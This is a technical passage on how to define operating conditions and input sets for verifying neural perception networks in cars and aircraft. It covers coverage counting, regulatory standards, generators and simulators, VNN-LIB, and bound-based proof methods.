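EASA wants specialists in both the system and the component to review the factors, their ranges and their dependencies. Developers must then collect data according to the ODD and check that the data are complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide the space of factors into boxes and count the data points in each. The data are representative if the points are independent samples from the right distribution.

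A single data set can hardly serve both to test rare conditions and to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose 5% of driving is in rain, 5% is at night, and the two are independent. Then 0.25% of scenes are both wet and dark. By the 3/n rule, the network must process 300 of these scenes without an error to show that it errs in at most 1% of them. A representative sample would need about 120,000 scenes to contain that many. It takes much less effort to collect 300 wet night scenes on purpose and keep a separate random sample for estimating the overall error rate.

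Factors such as altitude and time of day are easy to check in this way, but EASA warns that they may not describe images fully, since nobody can list every possible background. The advice is also not very detailed, and developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a framework for defining them.

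The rules are still changing. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

The aviation industry is also writing its own standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting for 7 December. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027. An earlier target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator. At that time,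 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot.

According to that presentation, the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It will also go no higher than assurance level C. In aviation, the stricter levels A and B apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so developers could not use the standard for networks in those functions.

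### Counting combinations

Checking coverage means comparing the data with the combinations of conditions in the description, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute, would take more than 18 years.

Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests than covering every combination, because it only requires every pair of values of any two factors to occur together in at least one test. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary.

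Twenty-five tests are not quite enough for ten factors. Each pair of values would have to occur exactly once, and each value of a factor in exactly five tests. Any given test would therefore share its value for each factor with four other tests. Those four would have to be different tests for each factor, because a test that shared two values with the given one would repeat a pair. Ten factors would thus require 40 other tests, but there are only 24, which limits 25 tests to at most six factors.

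For ten factors with five possible values each, 45 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. The first 25 tests use every choice of two digits a and b from 0 to 4, with five factors set to a, b, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b, modulo 5. Any two of these values determine a and b, so the 25 tests cover all pairs among the five factors. Each of the other five factors copies a different one of the first five, so the only pairs still missing are those in which a factor and its copy have different values. Another 20 tests cover these, one for each ordered pair of different digits, with the first five factors all set to one digit and their copies to the other.

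These 45 tests replace nearly ten million, but they miss most failures that need three conditions at once. There are 120 ways to choose three factors, each with 125 combinations of values, which makes 15,000 triples. Each test covers 120 triples, so 45 tests cover at most 5,400, or 36%. If the network fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the paint is worn, the tests may well include every pair of these conditions but never all three together.

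Pairwise tests are not a random sample either, so applying the 3/n rule to their results does not give an error rate in use. One test per combination also shows little about the range of situations within that combination. If a single value stands for all rain between 0 and 2.5 millimetres an hour, a test in drizzle covers that value, but the network might still fail at 2 millimetres an hour.

Large data sets can leave most combinations empty. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work on VerticalCAS, but nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind. The rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%), and into 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations left after applying the physical rules (2.6%). Their program also lists the empty combinations, so engineers can turn these into new simulations and repeat the count. Stefani and colleagues point out that a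 combination counts as covered if it contains a single data point, and that coverage shows only that somebody tested there, not that the network behaved correctly.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Coverage can only be measured against a list of conditions, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, addresses what that list may lack. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance is insufficient, and it explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms. A triggering condition is a feature of a scene that exposes such an insufficiency. For example, glare could be a triggering condition for a camera that is working as intended.

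The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous scenarios require analysis, system changes and targeted tests. Unknown ones need a different kind of evidence because nobody can write tests for them in advance. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, summarises the aim in *Automotive Industry Insights* as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones.

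Engineers can estimate part of that likelihood from driving records. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for doing so in 1953, crediting Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose engineers log at most one unusual condition in each of 10,000 independent drives, and 12 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next drive brings a new kind is then about 0.12%. In a fleet that makes 1,000 drives a day, about one drive a day would meet a new kind. The estimate does not show how many of these new conditions are dangerous, and it leaves out conditions that nobody noticed in the records.

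### How a description fails in practice

An unlisted factor usually shows up as errors that the listed factors cannot explain. The table for light rain, for example, has no row for camera height. Suppose a carmaker installs Yang and Rinard's network, trained with the camera at a height of 20 units, in a van whose camera is at 24. Raising the camera makes the same offset look smaller. If the camera points straight ahead and the network relies on the slant of the centreline, it would output 25 units for a true offset of 30. The controller would treat this reading as the lane centre and hold the van 25 centimetres too far to the right. The test score would not reveal this error if all the test images came from cars.

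Willers and colleagues suggest two steps for finding such omissions. Developers first specify the relevant factors, including tolerances in how the sensor is mounted, and check that their variations occur in the data with the right frequencies. They then analyse the images, for instance with a network that compresses each one into a short list of numbers, and look for kinds of image that the data lack. This can reveal gaps that are hard to name, but it would not have revealed the van if no image from a van was available.

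Missing combinations of conditions are easy to overlook because each condition can look well covered on its own. Suppose a data set has 9,000 images of dry roads by day, 500 of wet roads by day and 500 of dry roads at night. A table that lists one factor at a time would show 500 wet images and 500 night images, but not that the data set has no images of wet roads at night, when headlights reflect off the surface. The network could score 98% on both the wet images and the night images and still fail on most images of wet roads at night.

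A description can also be complete and precise but useless on the road if the vehicle cannot detect whether a condition holds. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (the conditions in which people will use the vehicle) and the current operational domain (the conditions around it at a given moment). ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so a vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. To start that manoeuvre, it has to detect that it has left, but the standard does not set requirements for monitoring.

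The table for light rain limits water depth, but a car without a suitable sensor can't tell when the water is too deep. It would drive on without giving an alert, and its records would show normal operation until its estimates went wrong. The engineers could replace water depth with something the car can measure, such as the contrast of the lane markings, although contrast may stay high even when reflections cause the network to make errors. The operator could instead keep the cars off the road when a weather service reports more than a certain amount of rain. That rule would be easy to enforce but would also keep them off many roads that are dry enough.

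## Turning the conditions into a set of inputs a verifier can use

A verifier cannot check a network on "straight roads in daylight". It needs an input set, a mathematical description of exactly which arrays of numbers to cover. Let F be the set of feasible inputs, everything the camera could record in the covered conditions, and let X be the input set that the verifier receives. The value of a proof depends on one rule:

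*if F ⊆ X and the property holds for every x in X, then it holds for every x in F.*

X may include all of F and more. A proof over X then holds for every real image, but the attempt may fail because of inputs the camera would never record. If X misses some feasible inputs, the proof may succeed even though the network fails on one of those inputs, and the verifier's output would not show this.

Suppose a network compares two neighbouring pixels and reports the edge of a lane marking when the first is brighter than the second by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. On bare road, neighbouring pixels never differ by more than 0.1, so the network never reports an edge there. If the input set X allows both pixels any brightness from 0 to 1, the verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0), which bare road cannot produce. If X contains only the pairs that differ by at most 0.2, it still includes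 every pair that bare road can produce, and the proof succeeds.

Now suppose the network is more sensitive in the dark and reports an edge at a difference of 0.05 when both pixels are below 0.2. An engineer who builds X from daytime images, with brightness between 0.4 and 1, gets a valid proof, but the network reports false edges at night.

Inputs in F that are missing from X weaken a proof but not a counterexample. If a verifier finds a counterexample and an engineer confirms that the camera could record it, the network has a real fault.

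### Boxes around known images

The simplest input set starts from one stored image and lets every value in it change by at most ε. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, so the set is a box with 3,072 dimensions. One benchmark that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each side of the box is then at most 2/255 long, so the box fills at most

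*(2/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸*

of the cube of all possible inputs.

Volume is a poor measure of realism, so this number does not show that the box is useless. Nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like television static, which need no proof. Yang and Rinard's road images depend on only two numbers, offset and angle, so they form a surface with zero volume. A set of zero volume can therefore contain every feasible input. It is also possible for a large set to contain none. For example, the images whose top-left pixel is brighter than 0.5 fill half the cube, but none of them is feasible if that pixel always shows the simulated sky, which has a brightness of 0. Volume also shrinks quickly as the number of values grows. A set that allows each of 3,072 values 99% of its range fills only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube.

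With ε = 1/255, the box covers sensor noise of one brightness level, but not a passing cloud that darkens the whole scene by two levels. Camera movement is much harder to cover, because when a side line moves across a pixel of the simulated road, that pixel's brightness changes from 0.3 to 1.0, or by about 179 levels.

Raising ε to 0.7 would cover this change, but the box would then be far too large. Every pixel of the simulated road has a brightness between 0 and 1, so a box with ε = 0.7 around any road image contains the uniformly grey image with brightness 0.5. The boxes around images taken at offsets of −40 and 40 therefore share this grey image, and a correctness claim for both boxes would require the network to give it an answer close to −40 and also close to 40, which is impossible.

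Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, illustrate the problem with a handwritten digit. They measured a distance of 17.16 between the original image and a brightened copy, and 16.02 between the original and a copy with random noise. The brightened digit should clearly keep its label, but the right label for the noisy one is less obvious. Any limit on this distance that includes the brightened copy also includes the noisy one.

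Engineers can test whether a box covers sensor noise by photographing an unchanging scene many times. They need to check whole images rather than individual values, because small failure rates add up over thousands of values. If each value independently stays within ε in 99.99% of photographs, all 3,072 values stay within it in only 74% of them.

### Changes in lighting and camera position

Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead describe the change itself. For lighting, they replace each pixel value p with μp + ν, where μ controls the contrast and ν the brightness. They place this formula in front of the network as an extra layer, so the verifier treats μ and ν as unknown inputs and covers every combination within the chosen limits. They handle shifts and changes of scale the same way.

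This keeps the pixels' values linked to one another. If μ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and ν from −0.1 to 0.1, the brightness of the simulated road's surface ranges from 0.17 to 0.43 and that of its centreline from 0.53 to 0.87. A box with these limits includes an image in which the two differ by only 0.10. Under the formula, however, the surface and the centreline change together, so they always differ by at least 0.36. A network that needs a difference of 0.2 to find the centreline would pass with the formula and fail with the box.

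The formula applies the same μ and ν to the whole image, so it can't represent a shadow that falls across half the road. Shifting a flat image also leaves out some effects of camera movement, because nearby objects should shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces should come into view.

In the competition benchmark MetaRoom, a camera in a room moves by up to 10⁻⁵ metres or turns by up to 0.00025°. The designers use dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to work out what the camera would see from a slightly different position. They compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and give the verifier the box between these limits. An image has 5,376 values, so the box has 5,376 dimensions, although only one number describes the movement. If the limits are right for every position along the way, not just for a sample, the box contains every image from the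 movement. It also contains many images that no camera position produces.

The benchmark models realistically how an image changes, but its movements are far smaller than those that matter to a robot. A box for movements of up to 10⁻⁵ metres in either direction spans 0.02 millimetres, so it takes 500 boxes to cover one centimetre. A robot moving at one metre a second travels 3.3 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second, which would take about 1,700 boxes. Covering one degree of rotation takes 2,000 boxes. If the camera can move a centimetre and turn a degree at the same time, covering every combination takes a million boxes for one object in one room under one kind of light.

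### Simulators and camera models

A simulator can describe many kinds of change at once. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) proposes making the simulator part of the property that the verifier checks. The simulator has explicit settings, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. It turns these settings into an image, and the perception network has to recover them from the image to within a tolerance. This is close to Yang and Rinard's definition of correctness, with the simulator as the observation process. Engineers can leave irrelevant settings, such as decorative details, out of the comparison. *CAMUS* also separates perception from the part of the system that decides what to do, so a carmaker could prove the perception network correct once and use it in countries with different traffic rules.

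Their small experiment uses black and white images of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels, in which each white pixel is an obstacle. The network must raise an alert whenever an obstacle is in the bottom half of the image. The researchers could describe the simulator's images with the simple constraint that each pixel is either 0 or 1, so they did not need to translate the simulator into logic.

For 7 × 7 images, this constraint allows 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, inputs. According to the paper, only 19,650 images of this size are possible, which is the number of ways to place at most three obstacles on 49 pixels. The input set is much larger than necessary, but the proof succeeded, so it covers all 19,650. The researchers had used 500 images for training and 500 for testing, so most of the 19,650 were new to the network. For 3 × 3 images, the training and test sets together contained all 512 possibilities,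 so running the network on each of them would have checked every case without a verifier.

The fastest solver took 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3 images and 434 seconds for 7 × 7 images, about 10,000 times as long for five times as many pixels. Two of the four solvers proved nothing at any size. Specialised network verifiers are much faster than the general-purpose logic solvers Girard-Satabin and colleagues used, but a driving simulator may have thousands or millions of settings. They left translating a realistic simulator into a formula to future work.

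The camera can be modeled exactly when the scene is simple. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for automated landing that rewrites the camera's geometry as a neural network and joins it to the network under test. An ordinary verifier can then check the two together, but each new runway needs a new camera network. A second method builds the scene out of triangles and divides the camera positions into regions from which the camera records exactly the same image, so the perception network has to process only one image per region. But there can be as many regions as there are possible images, and the largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. A later version uses ranges of pixel values instead of single images and handles much larger problems.

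Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulated images to be realistic and to represent the variety of situations the network must handle. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also relies on simulation. Its method requires a scene that divides into separate objects and a model of how the system moves, and the paper concludes that real scenes would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

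Engineers can provide such a guarantee by enlarging the input set. If they can show that a real image never differs from the simulated image for the same state by more than δ at any pixel, they can put a box of size δ around every simulated image, and the combined set contains every feasible input. For the simulated road, this works only while δ is small. Worn paint could easily lower the brightness of a side line from 1.0 to 0.8, which would require δ = 0.2. But the road surface could then be as bright as 0.5 and the centreline as dark as 0.5, so the input set would include images with no visible centreline. A network that relies on the centreline would fail, even though faded side lines alone might not affect it.

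### Learned image generators

Developers who cannot write a good camera model can instead train a generator, a neural network that learns to produce images resembling those in a data set. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained one for a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The generator's inputs are four numbers, namely the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning but account for remaining differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

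The control system shrinks each camera image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to the network's input to form a single network with four inputs. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering command in each cell for every permitted value of the latent variables. These bounds let them prove that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10° of straight, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not rule out that an aircraft near the edge and pointing away from the centre would leave the runway.

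*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out two simplifications that made this possible: reducing the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour, and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it and has a simpler architecture. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the input set after seeing their first results. The generator often produced images with visible defects when the latent variables were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the combinations. Such a cut is harmless if the discarded images could never occur, but it can also make a proof easier by removing difficult real images.

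To check what the generator covers, Katz and colleagues searched, for each of the 10,000 training images, for the closest image the generator could produce at the same position and heading. They define recall as the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance r. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white, or changing all 128 pixels by about 23 brightness levels. Narrowing the latent range did not reduce recall much. Measuring recall also revealed a serious fault in another generator, which had learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would have left out every image that shows a dash.

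Good recall in this test is still weak evidence about a real runway. The 10,000 images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator had trained on the same images, so the test measures how well it reproduces simulated images it has already seen. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

Four numbers can generate only a thin slice of a 128-dimensional space, so almost every image, including the training images, lies at least slightly outside the generated set. A limit on how fast the network's output changes can extend a proof to nearby images. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between images, the output for an image within r of a generated one differs from the generated image's output by at most L × r. With L = 2 metres and r = 0.5, a proof about an estimated position must leave a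 margin of 1 metre. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the generator with pixel noise in future work, which would also thicken the set.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator to alter existing images. It learns from pairs of original and altered images and then produces altered versions of a new original. For an original image x, the input set is

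*{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},*

where z holds the latent variables, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and spread of the alterations that the generator has learned for x. The limit δ determines how far the alteration may depart from its average. Wu and colleagues tested the method on 100 correctly classified images for each kind of alteration:

| Data and alteration | Proofs at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
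|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small colour photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The competition uses the version for slanted digits. Its network has 792 inputs, and 784 of them are the pixels of the original digit, which leaves eight latent variables. Generators of this kind usually assume that each latent variable follows a standard normal distribution. If so, a single variable is between −0.5 and 0.5 in 38% of cases. Even the largest δ in the table would then cover fewer than one in 2,000 of the alterations that the generator has learned, because all eight variables have to be in that range at once.

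Wu and colleagues use sample images and a theorem from earlier work to argue that the generator is realistic. According to the theorem, if the generator's training error is low enough, then with high probability some z of length at most α produces an image within β of any given real alteration. This is weaker than containment because it is probabilistic, it leaves a distance β, and α may be larger than the δ in the proof. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice, and recommends that people inspect both the generated alterations and the counterexamples. A counterexample that looks wrong to a person suggests a fault in the generator, and developers can then collect more training data of that kind.

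### Measuring the gap to real images

To move beyond visual inspection, engineers need real camera images that were not used in training. Suppose they take 300 of these independently across the permitted conditions, with the aircraft's true position known each time, and r is the largest distance from any of them to the generated set. By the 3/n rule, they can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such images lie within r. If a verifier covers everything within r of the generated images, the complete claim combines a proof with a statistical estimate. At 30 images a second, the remaining 1% could still leave up to 1,080 images an hour outside the proof.

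A single r has to be large enough for the worst conditions. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead describe the gap between simulation and reality with a function. For a camera, such a function could allow a small difference at noon and a larger one when the sun is low, so the input set would be larger only where the simulator is less accurate. Engineers would still have to show that the function is a valid bound for images.

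Mitra and colleagues describe another approach, which starts with a model of perfect sensor readings and learns the noise from real data. A generator reproduces ordinary noise such as blur. For more disruptive effects, such as reflected laser pulses in a lidar sensor, a classifier predicts which parts of the reading will be wrong. Its developers plan to include a statistical bound on the modelling error in the proof, since the guarantee otherwise holds only if the noise model matches reality.

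### Constraints on a late layer

An engineer can also avoid describing images by working with the values in a perception network's last layers. There are far fewer of these values than in the first layers, and they represent features that matter for the output. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used this approach to study an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to drive to. One requirement was that its output must never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

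They first trained a small classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the values in a late layer. They also recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, those became its limits. The verifier searched for a combination of values within all the limits for which the classifier detects a right-hand bend and the last layers steer far left. It found none, so the network will not steer far left in a right-hand bend for any image that produces values within the limits, provided the classifier recognises the bend correctly.

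Cheng and colleagues often needed a tighter set than a box, so they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons each range from 0 to 1 and the second always exceeds the first by 0 to 0.2, adding this constraint removes 82% of the square of possible values, including combinations such as (1, 0) that no training image produced.

Limits derived from everything the earlier layers could produce would be sound, but that analysis covers all arrays of pixels, and the resulting counterexamples were images without any texture, which experts rejected. Limits based on training images avoid this problem but may exclude real images. If n images are independent samples from the same source, the chance that the next one from that source sets a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron is at most 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 images and 100 neurons, the chance that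 it falls outside the limits for at least one neuron is at most 2%. Cheng and colleagues therefore make the proof conditional on a run-time monitor, which warns during operation when a value is outside its limits.

The classifier is another weak point. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one bend in twenty, the proof leaves out 0.5% of all images, and the monitor may not catch them because their values can be within the limits. Cheng and colleagues account for this with a probabilistic guarantee, but the missed images may be the dangerous ones. If the early layers mistake a bend for a straight road, both the classifier and the steering output receive values that indicate a straight road. The car then drives straight on, and the proof doesn't cover the image because the classifier excluded it.

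The method did not work for some conditions. A classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network's late layers had discarded that information. The researchers also could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend. They suspect that the proof failed because of a flaw in the network itself.

### A contrast from language

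Networks that classify sentences have a similar problem, but a sentence can't be changed by a small numerical amount, as a pixel's brightness can be changed by 1/255. The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues include in the competition, covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognising medical questions to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. Its designers start from a sentence and create variants with the same meaning by changing letters or words or having a language model rephrase it. Another network turns each variant into an embedding, which in this benchmark is a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the classifier must give every point in the box the same label.

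Many points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence. An engineer can display a pixel counterexample and judge whether a camera could record it, but may have no way to turn an embedding back into words. The box can also easily miss new variants. If the 30 numbers vary independently, a box around 20 variants contains another variant from the same source with probability (19/21)³⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 variants, the probability rises to 94%. Even then, users may phrase the question in ways that the software for creating variants never would.

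### Comparing the input sets

Fewer varying numbers generally make a proof easier, but the proof then relies more heavily on whatever turns those numbers into inputs.

| Input set | Numbers that vary | Realism | What a proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around an image | 3,072 for a small colour image | Covers slight noise; most of the box is patterns that no camera records | The property for every image in the box |
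| Change in lighting or camera position | One or two; 5,376 once MetaRoom converts the movement into a box | Good for small changes to one scene | The property for every change within the limits, in that scene |
| Simulator or camera model | Two for the simulated road | As good as the simulator | The property for every simulated image |
| Learned generator | Four for the taxiing aircraft | Close to the training images, with no guarantee beyond them | The property for every generated image |
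| Limits on a late layer | One per neuron in the layer | Based on real images, but hard to interpret | The property for every image within the limits, if the classifier recognises the condition |
| Box around sentence embeddings | 30 | Many points may match no sentence | The same label for every point in the box |

Engineers can combine these sets. For example, a simulator can model the camera's movement, while a box around each simulated image covers sensor noise. For a camera on a known road, this combination offers the clearest way to show that the set contains the real images, because engineers can measure each part separately. A learned generator is more useful when nobody can model the scene, but the evidence that it covers real images is then mostly statistical.

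### Writing the set in VNN-LIB

Finally, the engineer has to write the input set in VNN-LIB. A box needs a lower and an upper limit for each value, so 3,072 values need 6,144 inequalities. Queries can combine conditions with "and" and "or", so one query can cover several boxes. The language has addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not the sine and cosine needed to model a rotating camera.

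Version 1.0 also assumes a single network with one input and one output, so benchmark designers build whatever is missing into the network. The benchmark for slanted digits, for example, merges a generator and the network it feeds into one file. Another benchmark takes Katz and colleagues' combined network and checks whether its output stays close to a linear function of its input. Its designers had to add a connection that copies the input to the output so that the query could compare the two. Roy and colleagues object that the file being verified is then no longer the one that runs in the vehicle.

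Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (December 2025). A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. An engineer can therefore keep the generator and the perception network in separate files and require the generator's output to equal the perception network's input. A query can also refer to hidden layers, so an engineer can set limits like those of Cheng and colleagues without cutting off the last layers and saving them as a new network. Two copies of the same network can appear in one query, which helps with properties that compare the network's outputs for two images.

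Version 2.0 also requires a numeric type for each input and output. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, although networks run with rounded ones, and version 1.0 gave engineers no way to state which they meant. The supported arithmetic operations have not changed, so an engineer who needs a sine function must still build it into a network.

A VNN-LIB file defines X but cannot express whether X contains the feasible inputs. Two engineers can write identical queries even if one measured the camera's noise and the other guessed it, so the measurements that justify the limits have to accompany the file.

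## Carrying out the proof and finding what it covers

A verifier cannot run a network on infinitely many inputs, so it calculates with ranges of values instead. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to illustrate the method and its limits.

### Bounds for a small network

As a formula, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Consider

*y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,*

and the claim that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a lowest and a highest value through each step. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but does not prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in one ReLU and −1 in the other, and interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two inputs as unrelated.

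Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so the claim holds for every x in it.

Splitting the input range works well for a network with few inputs. For an image with 3,072 values, halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for images usually compute tighter bounds and split on the ReLUs instead.

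### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how each value depends on the input. If z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

*αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)*

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these are added, x cancels and y is at most 1, which proves the claim without a split.

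Linear bounds are often looser than this. Take

*y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −2 and 2.*

As x increases, y rises from 0 to 2 and then stays there. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3. With linear bounds, ReLU(x + 1) is at most 0.75(x + 2) and ReLU(x − 1) is at least α(x − 1). The best slope, α = 0.75, gives an upper bound of 2.25, whereas α = 0 gives 3 again. Some verifiers therefore search for good slopes automatically. But no slope can prove that y is at most 2.1, even though this is true.

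### Branch and bound

The proof succeeds after a split on the sign of x + 1. If x + 1 is at least 0, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1, and a slope of α = 1 gives y ≤ (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2. If x + 1 is negative, both ReLUs return 0, so y = 0.

Verifiers automate this with branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds (2.1 − y in the example). If this bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input sign is still undetermined and creates two subproblems, one for each sign. It then bounds the margin in each subproblem and splits again where necessary. The proof is complete when every subproblem is proved.

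Once the sign of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can settle the subproblem exactly. The loop must therefore end, but with 100 open ReLUs it could face up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of signs. Most proofs need far fewer subproblems. Ren and colleagues list search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five image classifiers. They also found that the bound nearly always improves with each split, so their program fixes several ReLUs at once and skips the steps in between. This reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%.

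Whether the search is guaranteed to end depends on the type of network. Bollig covers a proof that an algorithm can always determine whether a ReLU network has a given linear property, and another that no algorithm can settle some basic questions about recurrent networks, which feed their earlier values back in.

### Exact solving

Mixed-integer programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. To describe r = ReLU(z), where z is between l and u, an engineer adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

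*r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).*

If a is 1, these constraints force r to equal z, and if a is 0, they force r to be 0. For the network whose true maximum is 2, the solver returns exactly 2. An exact maximum is useful when nobody has set a tolerance yet and the goal is to find out how good a guarantee the network can support.

The solver has to try both values of a for many ReLUs, so its running time can grow very quickly. A verifier can reduce the work by first computing rough bounds. These often show that a ReLU's input has the same sign throughout the input set, in which case that ReLU needs no variable a.

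### The proof for the road network

Yang and Rinard used mixed-integer programming to bound the error of their road network. They first divided the camera positions into 960,000 tiles, with 800 steps of offset and 1,200 steps of angle. Within each tile, the true offset varies by only 0.1 units (half a centimetre) and the true angle by 0.1°.

They then computed a box around the images from each tile by finding the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can take. The upper half of the image always shows the sky, so its pixels are 0. In the lower half, each pixel corresponds to a ray that meets the road at some point, and this point moves as the camera moves within the tile. The brightness depends only on how far across the road the point lies, so they only needed to find the point's leftmost and rightmost positions. These extremes can occur only at a corner of the tile or where the ray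 points straight across the road. A few calculations per pixel therefore give a box that contains every image from the tile.

For each box, the solver found the smallest and largest offset and the smallest and largest angle that the network can return. This took four optimisations per tile, or 3.84 million in all. The last step compares these outputs with the truth. If the true value lies between l and u and the output lies between l′ and u′, the error is at most

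*max(u′ − l, u − l′).*

Suppose the true offset in a tile lies in [10.0, 10.1] and the network's output lies in [9.8, 10.4]. The output can be too high by at most 10.4 − 10.0 = 0.4 and too low by at most 10.1 − 9.8 = 0.3, so the error is at most 0.4 units. The largest such bound over all tiles limits the error at every covered camera position.

The optimisations took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly 0.6 seconds of processor time per optimisation. They produced the limits of 12.66 units and 7.13° given earlier. The observed maxima were 9.12 units and 4.08°.

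These worst cases are not typical. For 99% of the camera positions, the guaranteed offset error is at most 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. The car in the earlier lane-keeping example had 35 centimetres to spare on each side, so the network meets that limit in at least 99% of positions. Yang and Rinard's results show which 9,600 tiles make up the other 1%. Engineers need to look at these tiles individually, because 1% of positions can account for much more than 1% of driving time if a car tends to stay there.

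Part of the gap between the guaranteed and observed errors comes from the tiles. Comparing the highest output with the lowest true value can add as much as 0.1, the width of a tile, to the guaranteed error, even if the network is perfect. Most of a larger gap must come from images in the boxes that no camera position produces, or from real errors that the sampling missed.

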